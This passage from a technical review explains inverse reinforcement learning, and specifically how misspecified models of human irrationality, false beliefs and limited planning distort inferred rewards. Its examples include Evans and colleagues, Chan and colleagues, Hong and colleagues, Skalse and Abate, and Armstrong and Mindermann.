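Discounting can explain it. In the model, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose the doughnut shop gives 10 and then −4, the café gives 2 and then 12, and the discount rate k is 1.

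| Where Alice is | Nearer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on the route | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (3, 4 and 6 steps away) | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.79 |
| Beside the shop on the route (1 and 3 steps away) | – | 3.67 | 2.90 |

The café looks best to the walker at the start, so she heads for it. One step from the second shop, the doughnut looks better. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she doesn't foresee this change. Beth, a sophisticated walker with the same tastes, foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

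Under the richer model, Alice's single walk implies that either she chooses very randomly or she is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnut, but not so much more that she could have resisted the doughnut. When a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, another possible explanation for her detour is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues then gave the model three walks by the same person, who twice ate doughnuts and once took Beth's detour to the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A model with noise but no time inconsistency inferred that the person prefers doughnuts, and could only explain the detour as a random error.

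Evans and colleagues also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent judged that the walker prefers the café. They present this as a majority that agrees with their model, and give a margin of 7 points at 95 per cent confidence. For 50 people that margin should be about 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split, which guessing would also produce. The share of judges who chose the café also doesn't have to match the probability that a single observer would assign to that preference.

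Their other two experiments are better evidence that people look for systematic causes. In one, 120 people who had already seen Alice or Beth go to the café twice rated explanations of her walk, and they rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. In the other, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that background. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more than temptation, and their three most common explanations were also the model's three most plausible. All these judgements concern an invented walker, so they test whether the model's inferences match people's, not whether it recovers what a real person wants. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for later work.

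*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) models temptation as a conflict between a fast, automatic process and a slow, deliberate one, each with its own reward. A doughnut is worth 1 to the fast process and −1 to the slow one, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 to the fast process and 1 to the slow one. The person maximises the slow process's reward minus ψ times the fast reward she forgoes. If both snacks are within reach and ψ is 5, the doughnut scores −1 and the smoothie 1 − 5 = −4, so she eats the doughnut. If she starts further away, she walks round the doughnut to reach the smoothie.

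In simulation, Peysakhovich gave ordinary IRL 50 walks from every starting point and the true discount rates. It still inferred a liking for doughnuts, because walkers who start beside one eat it. An assistant relying on that inference would serve a doughnut rather than nothing, although the slow process would prefer nothing. Models of the right kind recovered both processes' rewards. When the observer was wrong about whether the fast process anticipates the slow one's later choices, one mistake still gave the right order of preferences, but the opposite mistake did not. Calling any of these answers correct assumes that the slow process's reward is what the person truly wants, which cannot be determined from behaviour.

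### Errors that reveal more than good choices do

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared many kinds of error in the same simulated tasks. They created each error by changing one part of the calculation an optimal planner uses, in which the value of a state is the highest available sum of reward and discounted future value.

| Planning error | Change to the calculation |
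|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Replaces the best action with a weighted average over actions, set by β |
| Illusion of control | Raises the probability of each outcome to the power n, then rescales |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value), then rescales |
| Loss aversion | Turns a gain r into log(1 + r), and a loss of the same size into −c log(1 + r) |
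| Attention to extremes | Tracks the most intense reward instead of the total |
| Steep discounting | Uses too small a discount factor |
| Short horizon | Ignores everything more than h steps away |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future more steeply than the far future |

The first test by Chan and colleagues used 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards. The observer knew exactly which error the person made and how strongly, saw up to 30 steps of behaviour, and computed the posterior exactly. They scored the result by log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gave the true reward, so lower is better. An observer who has learned nothing scores log 64 = 4.16.

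Many settings made inference harder, especially extreme ones. But every error except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the observer learned more than from an optimal person. The observer learned most from optimism with ω = 3.16, and second most from the illusion of control with n = 0.1. The latter setting is the reverse of the illusion, because it turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.53 and 0.47, so the person thinks she has little control.

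Optimal behaviour can reveal little about a person's rewards because the same action is often best under many different rewards. In one of Chan and colleagues' proofs, a person chooses between an action with an unknown positive reward θ and an action with a reward of 0. An optimal person always takes the first, so an observer learns nothing about the size of θ. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time if θ is 1, 88 per cent if it is 2 and 95 per cent if it is 3. An observer who knows β and sees enough choices can work out θ from how often the person takes the first action.

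The second test, a 5-by-5 grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards, gave similar results. In the third, a car had to merge between two others. The four candidate rewards differed in how much the driver cared about speed, so an observer who had learned nothing would score log 4 = 1.39. The score was 1.38 for drivers who planned seven steps ahead, because they all merged in much the same way. It was 0.69 for drivers who planned only three steps ahead, about what the observer would get by narrowing four candidates to two. Among the three-step planners, those who cared most about speed revealed their reward by leaving the road to overtake.

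Chan and colleagues also tried a method that searches for a single best reward in the car task. The inferred reward pointed in almost the same direction as the true one for the three-step drivers (cosine similarity 0.999) but in a quite different direction for the seven-step drivers (0.35). They started each search at the true reward, so the first figure makes the method look more accurate than it is.

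### A short-sighted walker

In the random MDPs and the car task, Chan and colleagues then tested an observer who did not know what kind of error the person was making and always assumed the Boltzmann rule. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the differences between kinds of error did. The result could be worse than the prior, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes. An observer who gives the true reward a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9, compared with 4.16 for one who learns nothing. Log loss is a less reliable measure of how much reward an assistant would lose, since optimizing a wrong reward sometimes leads to the right action.

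Chan and colleagues illustrate the damage with a walker on the ice grid who sees only four steps ahead. She goes to a smaller reward within that range because she can't see a larger one beyond it. Suppose the smaller reward is worth 1 and is four steps away, while the larger is worth 4 and is seven steps away. The observer knows the value of the nearer reward and thinks the farther one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. He models her walk as a single Boltzmann choice between the two destinations, with β = 2 and a discount factor of 0.9.

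| Farther reward | Discounted value, near and far | Predicted probability that she goes to the near one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 and 1.91 | 7% |
| 0 | 0.66 and 0 | 79% |

After one walk, the observer's odds that the farther reward is 0 are 10.5 to 1, and after two they are about 110 to 1. He is now 99 per cent sure that the best thing on the grid is worthless. If he had known about her horizon, he would have predicted the same walk for either value of the farther reward, and his odds would have stayed even. He would have learned nothing about that reward, which is much better than being almost certain of something false.

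A rough model of the person was often enough to avoid the worst errors in inference. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of the person's error but not its strength did much better than one who assumed the Boltzmann rule. So did an observer who mistook a short planning horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse. But Chan and colleagues say the observer still needs a precise model to learn more from an irrational person than from an optimal one. None of these tests used human participants because, Chan and colleagues explain, experimenters don't know a real person's true reward and so can't check the inferred reward against it.

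### False beliefs about the controls

The commuter who misjudged the traffic planned sensibly given slightly mistaken beliefs about the world. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) try to infer such beliefs and then use them to infer rewards.

1. Watch the person do several tasks with known rewards.
2. Find the beliefs about what each action does that make her choices most probable, assuming that she follows the Boltzmann rule with soft action values computed from those beliefs.
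3. Watch her do a task with an unknown reward, and run maximum-causal-entropy IRL with her beliefs in place of the real transitions.

The first step requires the observer to see her do more than one task. If he sees her aim for only one target, he can explain anything she does by assuming she expects every action to take her straight there. Several targets rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain all her routes.

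An experimenter could ask the commuter to get home as fast as possible every day for a month. He would still take the taxi on 59 per cent of days. If he adopts this goal, a liking for taxis can no longer explain his choices, so the observer can infer that he thinks the ride takes 8 minutes.

Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on a 7-by-7 grid with a simulated person whose four controls were scrambled. A button that she believed would move her left might move her down. If the target is on her left, she keeps pressing that button and travels down the grid, and an observer who assumes she understands the controls will think she wants something at the bottom. Standard IRL failed to learn the reward. The same algorithm inferred accurate rewards when it used a model of her beliefs about the controls, learned in advance from tasks with known rewards. A rival method that inferred the beliefs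 and the reward together, without those tasks, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

The simulation favoured the method because Reddy and colleagues collected 1,000 demonstrations for each training task on this grid, and because the simulated person never noticed that her buttons did not do what she thought. They expect fixed beliefs to be realistic for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it unintuitive, such as the operator of a remote robot arm. Their study with people playing the game Lunar Lander tested assistance, not reward inference.

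### Alternatives, information and unfinished plans

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 essay by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, discusses mistakes about the person's situation. An observer may be wrong about which actions were open to the person or what the person knew. An observer makes the first mistake by not realising that the commuter's bicycle was punctured that week, and the second by not realising that he was wrong about the traffic. Both mistakes are easy to make because a record of what somebody did rarely includes what else they could have done or what they knew.

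Long-term plans are also easy to misread. A student who studies every night before an examination accepts many unpleasant evenings for a later benefit, but an observer who sees only the evenings may conclude that she enjoys them. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the most plentiful data, such as records from internet services, consist of short glimpses of many people, whereas a plan is visible only in a long record of one person. If 40 per cent of students are studying on a given evening, the same 40 per cent may study every evening, or every student may study two evenings in five. These patterns suggest different rewards, but an observer cannot tell them apart from short glimpses.

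Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan examined mistakes about the available actions more closely in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). They classified the ways a person's real options can differ from those the observer assumes, and simulated the effects. Some kinds of mistake were harmless on average, because gains in some tasks balanced losses in others. These were among the kinds in which the best option was in both the real set and the assumed one. In the most damaging kinds, the observer assumed the person had an excellent option that she did not have, and could come to believe the opposite of the truth.

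The effect of a wrong human model depends partly on whether the observer leaves out an option or adds one. An observer who forgets that the commuter could walk home computes that each taxi ride favours reward B by 2.72 to 1, when the right figure is 2.74. After five rides his probability for B is 99.3 per cent, almost the same as with the correct model, because the commuter hardly ever walks under either reward. Forgetting a poor option makes little difference, but adding a good one that the commuter doesn't have distorts the inference much more, as the puncture showed. Similarly, if the commuter loves cycling but somebody has stolen his bicycle, an observer who doesn't know about the theft will see him never cycle and infer that he dislikes it.

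### Good predictions from a wrong reward

Steinhardt and Evans warn against relying on the inferred reward's predictions of new behaviour to catch such errors, because a model can fit what people do while being wrong about why. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model in which she loves smoking will predict her future smoking very well, but an assistant that acts on it will keep giving her cigarettes.

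Testing predictions rules out some wrong models. The observer who considers only rewards A and B expects too many taxis under B, and a few months of records would show the error. A more flexible reward can let a wrong model pass the test. Once the observer can fit the strength of the liking, he predicts the commuter's choices perfectly but still misjudges what the commuter wants by seven minutes a ride.

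As with the row of bicycles beside the taxi rank, we could tell the two explanations apart by changing something that affects the commuter's mistake but not his reward. If a screen at the office door starts to show real taxi times, a commuter who cares only about time will cut his taxi rides from 59 to 27 per cent of days, but an observer who inferred that he likes taxis will still predict 59 per cent.

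## How much model error reward inference tolerates

No human model is exactly right, so an observer needs to know how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. Two mathematical studies of this question have conclusions that look opposed. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward, under conditions they consider reasonable. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a tiny error about a person's discount factor can make the inferred reward very different from the true one.

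### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues represent a reward as a list of parameters, such as how much the commuter likes taxis. The observer chooses the parameters that make the observed actions most probable under his model of the human. The reward error is the squared distance between these parameters and the true ones. If the observer infers a liking of 0.7 when the true value is 0, the error is 0.49.

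The model error is the relative entropy, also called KL divergence, between the person's real choice probabilities and those the model predicts for the true reward:

model error = average over states of Σ P(a | s) log(P(a | s) / P_model(a | s))

The average weights each state by how often the person visits it. For the commuter who believes the taxi takes 8 minutes when it takes 15, the model error is 0.24. Hong and colleagues also use a stricter version, the largest relative entropy over all states and all possible rewards.

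They do not measure how much reward an assistant would lose by acting on the inferred parameters, because one can construct an environment that magnifies any small disagreement between two reward functions.

### An error placed exactly where the data lie

Hong and colleagues' first theorem is negative. For any MDP with continuous actions, any human model and any set of recorded actions, there is a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model, even on the stricter measure, but whose reward the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

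Suppose a driver can press the accelerator to any position between 0 and 1, and the observer has recorded five positions. Hong and colleagues choose a true reward far from the one the observer would infer, then make the driver unusually likely to choose the five recorded positions, but only under that true reward. If the observer's model gives the narrow strips around those positions a total probability of one in a million, and the driver is a thousand times as likely to use them, the model error is only about 0.006. The observer misses all the evidence for the true reward, though with the right model each recorded position would be strong evidence for it.

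The recorded data are very unusual, even though the theorem requires each recorded action to be the driver's most likely one. The strips are so narrow that the driver uses them only once in a thousand times, so the chance of five in a row is one in 10¹⁵. A second recording of the same driver would almost certainly miss the strips and lead to roughly the right reward. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and doubt that it would arise in practice.

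The construction also needs continuous actions. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, a commuter who has three ways home and cares only about time is most likely to cycle. If a real commuter with that reward took the taxi at least as often as he cycled, the model's error would be at least 0.12.

### When a small error stays small

The positive theorem assumes that choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against a parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount c. As the parameter rises, an action may become more likely and then less likely, but it cannot become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, and who will not switch to vanilla because chocolate becomes more rewarding. Under this assumption,

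expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × model error

With unlimited data, the proof uses the average log loss of the observer's model, which equals the unpredictability of the person's choices plus the relative entropy between those choices and the model's predictions. The relative entropy equals the model error at the true reward and is at least zero at any other reward, so the loss at the best-fitting reward is lower than at the true reward by at most the model error. Log-concavity makes the loss rise by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the best fit. The squared distance between the true reward and the best fit is therefore at most 2/c times the model error.

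This argument needs only the observer's model to be log-concave. Hong and colleagues also assume that the person's real behaviour is log-concave, and their published proof has a gap. It drops a term as if it were a relative entropy, but that term averages over actions chosen under a different reward and could have the wrong sign. Their formula also leaves out sampling error, so it gives a reward error of zero when the model is perfect, which no observer can expect from a few choices.

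For the commuter, the curvature is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that he takes a taxi. If β = 2 and the observer considers likings between 0 and 1, c is 0.78. A model error of 0.24 then limits the squared reward error to 0.61, so the inferred liking can be wrong by up to 7.8 minutes a ride. The actual error is 7 minutes. If the commuter misjudged the ride by one minute, the model error would be about 0.004, the limit would be just over one minute, and the actual error would be one minute. In this example the theorem's limit is close to the actual error, and a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward.

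The limit weakens quickly as the observer considers more extreme rewards. Someone who likes taxis as much as saving half an hour takes them more than 99 per cent of the time, and a stronger liking hardly changes how often they do. If the observer allows likings up to 3, c falls to 0.027 and the limit on the squared error rises to about 18, although the squared error in that range cannot exceed 9.

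Hong and colleagues conclude that refining a human model will steadily improve the inferred reward, but the theorem shows only that the upper limit on the error falls, and the error itself need not fall with it. A more realistic model may also predict behaviour less well. Suppose the commuter underestimates both the taxi and the bicycle journeys by seven minutes. The mistakes nearly cancel, he takes the taxi on 27 per cent of days, and an observer who knows of neither mistake correctly infers almost no liking for taxis. An observer who learns only about the bicycle mistake will infer a liking worth seven minutes a ride.

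### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues also work out limits on the model error for two common biases. In the first, the person has false beliefs about what their actions do. Let Δ be the largest total difference, over all states and actions, between the transition probabilities the person believes in and those the observer uses. Then

model error ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (maximum reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)²

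With 4 actions, a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the model error is at most 800 × Δ. Suppose a person thinks a move fails 5 per cent of the time when it really fails 10 per cent. Δ is then 0.1, because the person's belief is off by five percentage points for each of the two outcomes, and the model error is at most 80. This limit guarantees almost nothing, since an error of 80 would mean that the person's actions were typically e⁸⁰ times as probable as the observer predicted. To guarantee an error no larger than the commuter's 0.24, the person's beliefs about every action would have to be right to within about 0.015 percentage points. A tighter proof can remove the number of actions from the limit, because the logarithm of the Boltzmann sum never changes by more than the largest change in any action value, but the multiplier is still 200.

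For a short-sighted person, the model error is at most 2 × (number of actions) × (maximum reward) × (difference in discount factors), divided by (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂), where γ₁ and γ₂ are the person's discount factor and the one the observer assumes. If these are 0.8 and 0.9, the limit in the same example is 40. Under both formulas, the model error shrinks to zero as the observer's assumptions become correct, but the multipliers are far too large for an observer to use the formulas to judge whether a particular model is good enough.

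### The grid and the lunar lander

Hong and colleagues' experiments give a better idea of typical errors. In the first, a simulated person crosses an 8-by-4 grid with lava. She can stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue to a goal worth 3, and each move has a 30 per cent chance of taking her in a direction she didn't choose. The observer tries to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal too readily, while others discounted the future too steeply and settled for the waypoint. In all three versions of the grid, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

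The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer inferred the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations at a time. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game. The reward error was again larger when the model error was larger.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate the pooled games and used it to stand in for the real person. The observer's model followed this policy with probability α and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As α rose, both the model error and the reward error fell, with no sign of a sudden failure.

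The human test is less demanding than it sounds, because at α = 1 the observer's model is the imitation policy itself. The reward error therefore has to shrink by the end, and the test can only show whether it shrinks smoothly. Real modellers do not know which policy they are trying to reach, and may fix one mistake but leave another that the first had been offsetting. Pooling data from ten people also hides differences between them. In both the grid and the game, the observer had to infer only a single number, so the tests largely avoided the ambiguities that make reward inference hard.

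### Which errors each standard model tolerates

Skalse and Abate sort rewards into classes instead of measuring distances, and count an inference as successful if the inferred reward is in the same class as the true one. A human model is robust to a certain error if an observer using it is guaranteed to find the right class for every possible true reward, given unlimited data from a person who departs from the model in that way. The definition also requires that inference succeed when the model is correct, and that the person never behave in a way the model rules out.

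Two rewards are equivalent in a weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies. They are equivalent in a stronger sense if they put all policies in the same order, including random ones, which matters to an assistant that cannot find or carry out the best policy. Suppose one reward gives cycling, taxi and walking values of −1, −1.5 and −3, and another changes only the taxi, to −1.2. Both rank the three ways home identically. Cycling on four days out of five and walking on the fifth averages −1.4, which is better than always taking the taxi under the first reward but worse under the second.

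A lemma shows that a model tolerates an error exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for some other reward in the same class as the true one. For example, an observer who assumes β = 2 when the commuter's β is 4 infers a reward twice the true one, which ranks all policies in the same order. The table gives the results for the three standard models.

| Assumed model | Departures that preserve the optimal policies | Departures that preserve the order of all policies |
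|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any behaviour that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most likely | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Behaviour that the model predicts for another reward with the same optimal policies | A wrong weight on entropy |

The optimality model tolerates no error. Each set of best actions belongs to exactly one class of rewards, so the observer takes any departure from that set as a sign of a different class. Even when the person really is optimal, the model does not determine how the reward ranks all policies, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions.

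The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error under the weaker standard. Suppose the commuter cycles nine days in ten and otherwise picks one of the three ways home at random. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, and lets each way home have any value, will correctly infer that cycling is best. But he will conclude that the taxi and walking are each 17 minutes worse than cycling, when the real differences are 5 and 20 minutes. If the bicycle has a puncture, an assistant using this reward has no reason to choose the taxi over a half-hour walk.

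The weaker standard is also less impressive than it appears. When the reward can take any form, the best policy for a reward inferred with the Boltzmann model is to take the person's most frequent action in each state. An observer could find that policy by counting actions, without inferring a reward.

Under the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only errors in β. The true β may depend on the person's reward, so people may be more careful when they care more, but it must be the same in every state. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a driver who is careless only at confusing roundabouts, as in Lerner's model.

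Skalse and Abate place maximum causal entropy between the other two models. Its entropy bonus can make a suboptimal action the most likely one. If the museum visitor's tram took 8 minutes and both routes through the station took 10, she would take the bus 62 per cent of the time with β = 1. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer that the bus was best, so these two standard models can lead to different conclusions about what a person wants.

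### Tiny errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

Under either standard, none of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next. Outside such environments, any human model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping also tolerates no error in the discount factor, and any model whose predictions don't change when reward is shifted among an action's possible outcomes tolerates no error in the transition probabilities. Most plausible models have both properties.

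Requiring exactly the right class is strict, so in their later paper Skalse and Abate measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards. Their measure ignores scale and shaping, and runs from 0 for rewards that order all policies identically to 1 for opposite rewards. They proved that with any error at all in the discount factor or the transitions, the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. That corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards, where 90 would mean they were unrelated. Skalse and Abate had at first presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct order of policies.

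The proofs rely on rewards with large parts that cancel. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.90, but the visitor's real one is 0.91. An altered version of her ordinary reward subtracts 180 from the bus ride and adds 200 to both ways of continuing from the station. At 0.90 these changes cancel, since 0.90 × 200 = 180, so the observer cannot distinguish the altered reward from the ordinary one. At 0.91 they add 2 to the value of taking the bus, which makes it look better than the tram.

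Errors in transition probabilities cause the same problem. Suppose the observer believes the commuter's ferry is fast half the time. The observer cannot rule out a reward that adds 100 for a fast crossing and subtracts 100 for a slow one, because the two average to zero. If the ferry is really fast 51 per cent of the time, this reward adds 2 to the value of taking it, the equivalent of twenty minutes of travel.

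How much this matters depends on the discount factor used for planning. If an assistant plans with the observer's 0.90, the shaping in the inferred reward cancels and does no harm in the same town. For a visitor with ordinary rewards, the only remaining error is that the bus is valued at −1.91 instead of −1.90, a difference of six seconds. Skalse and Abate argue that assumptions about the true reward alone would not avoid their negative results. But here, knowing that the true reward has no large cancelling parts is enough to keep the error small.

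Some real decisions have large positive and negative parts that nearly cancel. A student may accept a year of effort worth −180 for a benefit worth 200 a year later. Her net gain is 0 if her yearly discount factor is 0.90, and 2 if it is 0.91. A small error about her patience can therefore cause a large error in an observer's estimate of how much she minds the effort.

### People who hardly care

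Skalse and Abate also prove that a model tolerates every sufficiently small change in the person's choice probabilities only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. Continuous models, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, never meet this condition.

The counterexamples are people who hardly care what happens. Suppose one commuter minds travel time a hundredth as much as usual, and another likes long trips to the same slight degree. With β = 2, the first cycles on 33.9 per cent of days and walks on 32.6 per cent, while the second cycles on 32.8 per cent and walks on 34.1 per cent. These rates differ by at most about one and a half percentage points, although the two commuters want opposite things. The distance measure ignores scale, so it counts confusing them as the largest possible error, even though neither would lose much if an assistant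 did so.

Skalse and Abate prove that requiring every reward to have a minimum size does not exclude such people, because adding shaping can enlarge a tiny reward without affecting behaviour. The observer would have to set limits on the size of the part of the reward that affects choices.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Hong and colleagues rule out by assumption the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate exploit. They explicitly assume that only one set of parameters fits the data best, and strong log-concavity already implies that no two rewards predict the same behaviour. If two did, every action would have to be more probable under the reward midway between them than under either reward, which is impossible because the probabilities add up to 1. An observer who allows arbitrary reward shaping therefore cannot use their theorem.

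On the 8-by-4 grid with five actions that Hong and colleagues used, a reward that can take any value for each state, action and next state has up to 5,120 free parameters. They inferred only one, the value of the goal. Changing that value cannot produce a reward of −180 for one step and 200 for the next, so their tests could not have revealed the failures that Skalse and Abate describe.

Skalse and Abate criticise the earlier work for assuming a unique best fit and leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined. They also object that it measures distance between parameters, since rewards with parameters far apart can lead to the same behaviour. Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of this and give a small navigation problem that violates log-concavity, in which going up is the best move when a parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. They also test the theorem's conclusion in experiments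 without checking whether its assumption holds.

Restricting the reward brings the two sets of results closer. Skalse and Abate show that if rewards depend only on the state and the action, their argument about wrong transition probabilities may no longer apply, because the observer cannot add 100 for a fast ferry and subtract it for a slow one. If only one transition has a reward, their argument about the discount factor may fail too. But they add that the restriction must be true of both the person and the algorithm, and that the Boltzmann model would still recover the exact order of policies only if the error amounted to a wrong β.

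Real applications fall between these extremes. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi-driver model had 22 features, and the Google Maps model had 360 million parameters. A short list of features leaves less room for hidden shaping but may omit something people want. When annotators compare complete responses from a language model, there are no later steps, so errors about discounting or transitions do not arise.

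### Whether limited planners favour the best action

The most permissive guarantee in the table requires the person to choose the best action most often in every state. Skalse and Abate do not apply this condition to people who plan in routines or with limited foresight, but the models and experiments described earlier suggest whether such people would meet it.

A planner who looks four steps ahead passes the test except where something beyond the fourth step would change her choice. Chan and colleagues' walker fails on the ice grid because it doesn't look far enough ahead. People with routines also pass in some cases and fail in others. Correa and colleagues' participants mostly found the shortest routes after some practice, so they probably favoured the best move in most places, but most of Tomov and colleagues' subway travellers set off the longer way. The commuter in Cundy and Filan's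 model fails when the prospect of wrong turns puts him off cycling.

Bounded planners therefore tend to fail in the particular states where an assistant could help them most. If the reward can take any form, the observer will treat each such mistake as a preference. Assuming a simpler reward can correct some of these errors. Suppose the commuter travels home from twenty places, with the same three choices each time, and misjudges the taxi at only one of them. An observer who assumes that his liking for taxis is the same everywhere will infer that it is worth only 0.4 minutes a ride, not seven, because his choices at the other nineteen places are evidence against a larger value.

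This correction does not work if the mistake occurs everywhere. For a commuter who never thinks of his bicycle, the model error is 1.28 at every place. If likings range from 0 to 1, Hong and colleagues' theorem then gives an upper bound of 18 minutes a ride on the observer's error, although the strongest liking the observer considers is worth only ten minutes.

The observer could use a human model with limited foresight, but he may then lose the guarantee from Hong and colleagues' theorem. Suppose there is an even chance that a walker does not see the farther of two rewards. As that reward grows, she becomes less likely to go to the nearer one, but the probability levels off at about a half because she cannot respond to a reward she does not see. A falling curve that levels off bends upwards, which is incompatible with strong log-concavity. Models that add up probabilities over hidden search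 budgets or routines can have the same shape. They may still give more accurate rewards, but the theorem does not bound their error.

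## Whether the human model can be learned from behaviour

A researcher who isn't sure which human model is right could try to learn it from data. Jacob and colleagues inferred people's search budgets along with their rewards, and Cundy and Filan inferred routines along with rewards, but both teams fixed the rest of the human model in advance. A more ambitious approach would assume nothing about how a person chooses, and would infer both what the person wants and what limits them from behaviour.

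Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explained in 2015 why more data would not be enough. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

For the commuter, the table would list his choice for every evening, price and weather forecast, but not which choices were mistakes. An assistant that reproduces the table perfectly will take a taxi whenever he would. To do better than he does, it needs a way to separate the parts of his behaviour to keep from the parts to discard. Predictive accuracy, the usual standard for a model, can't provide this, because two models can make identical predictions while treating different choices as mistakes. Asking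 what the human brain is really optimising doesn't help either, since Christiano's best guess at a principled answer is something like reproductive success. He thinks simple error models are good enough for driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company.

### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised this difficulty as a theorem. They call the human model a planner, p, which maps a reward function R to a policy. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. They assume the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so watching the person for longer would give no new information.

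For every policy π and every reward, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward. This theorem holds because one such planner ignores the reward and always returns π.

In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners, so the observer needs a prior over planners before behaviour can count as evidence. Suppose the commuter takes a taxi every evening, and the observer is comparing reward A (time only) with reward B (time and a liking for taxis). A planner must pick one of three ways home for each reward, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 planners. Three of the nine pick the taxi under reward A, and three pick it under reward B. If the observer finds all nine equally plausible, the taxi rides tell him nothing about the reward.

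This ambiguity is worse than rescaling, which is harmless. It is also worse than the ambiguities that an observer can reduce by watching an optimal person in other environments, because a planner that ignores the reward can fit what someone does in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption.

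They also ask how badly an assistant could do if it knew nothing about the reward. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. The assistant's regret under a reward R and its regret under the opposite reward, −R, add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under R, so at least one of them must be half that gap or more. For example, if there are two ways home and each is worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 when one way is worth 1 and the other −1. This is a worst case, and the theorem does not show that such rewards are likely.

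### Three explanations that fit too well

When many explanations fit the same behaviour, the usual way to choose is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here because three absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit. The table applies these three to the commuter who always takes a taxi, with a more sensible explanation for comparison.

| How he chooses | What he wants | What an assistant should then do |
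|---|---|---|
| Takes the taxi whatever he wants | Nothing; every way home is worth 0 | Anything |
| Takes whatever has the highest immediate reward | 1 for the taxi, 0 for the rest | Order a taxi |
| Takes whatever has the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the taxi, 0 for the rest | Anything but order a taxi |
| Overlooks the bicycle, then takes the best of the rest | To save time | Remind him of the bicycle |

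Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for any planner and reward that fit the commuter's behaviour is 10,000 bits long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns it into a program for his policy. A few more instructions turn that into a program for any of the three absurd pairs, for example by defining a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward. If the added instructions take at most 50 bits for each pair, each has a complexity of at most 10,050 bits.

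Similarly, if a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before applying p. The two reversals cancel and take only a few bits to describe. The observer therefore has another pair, of about the same complexity, in which the commuter wants the longest possible trip and is very bad at getting it.

Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results only for "reasonable" languages, which they define as languages where the necessary additions are short.

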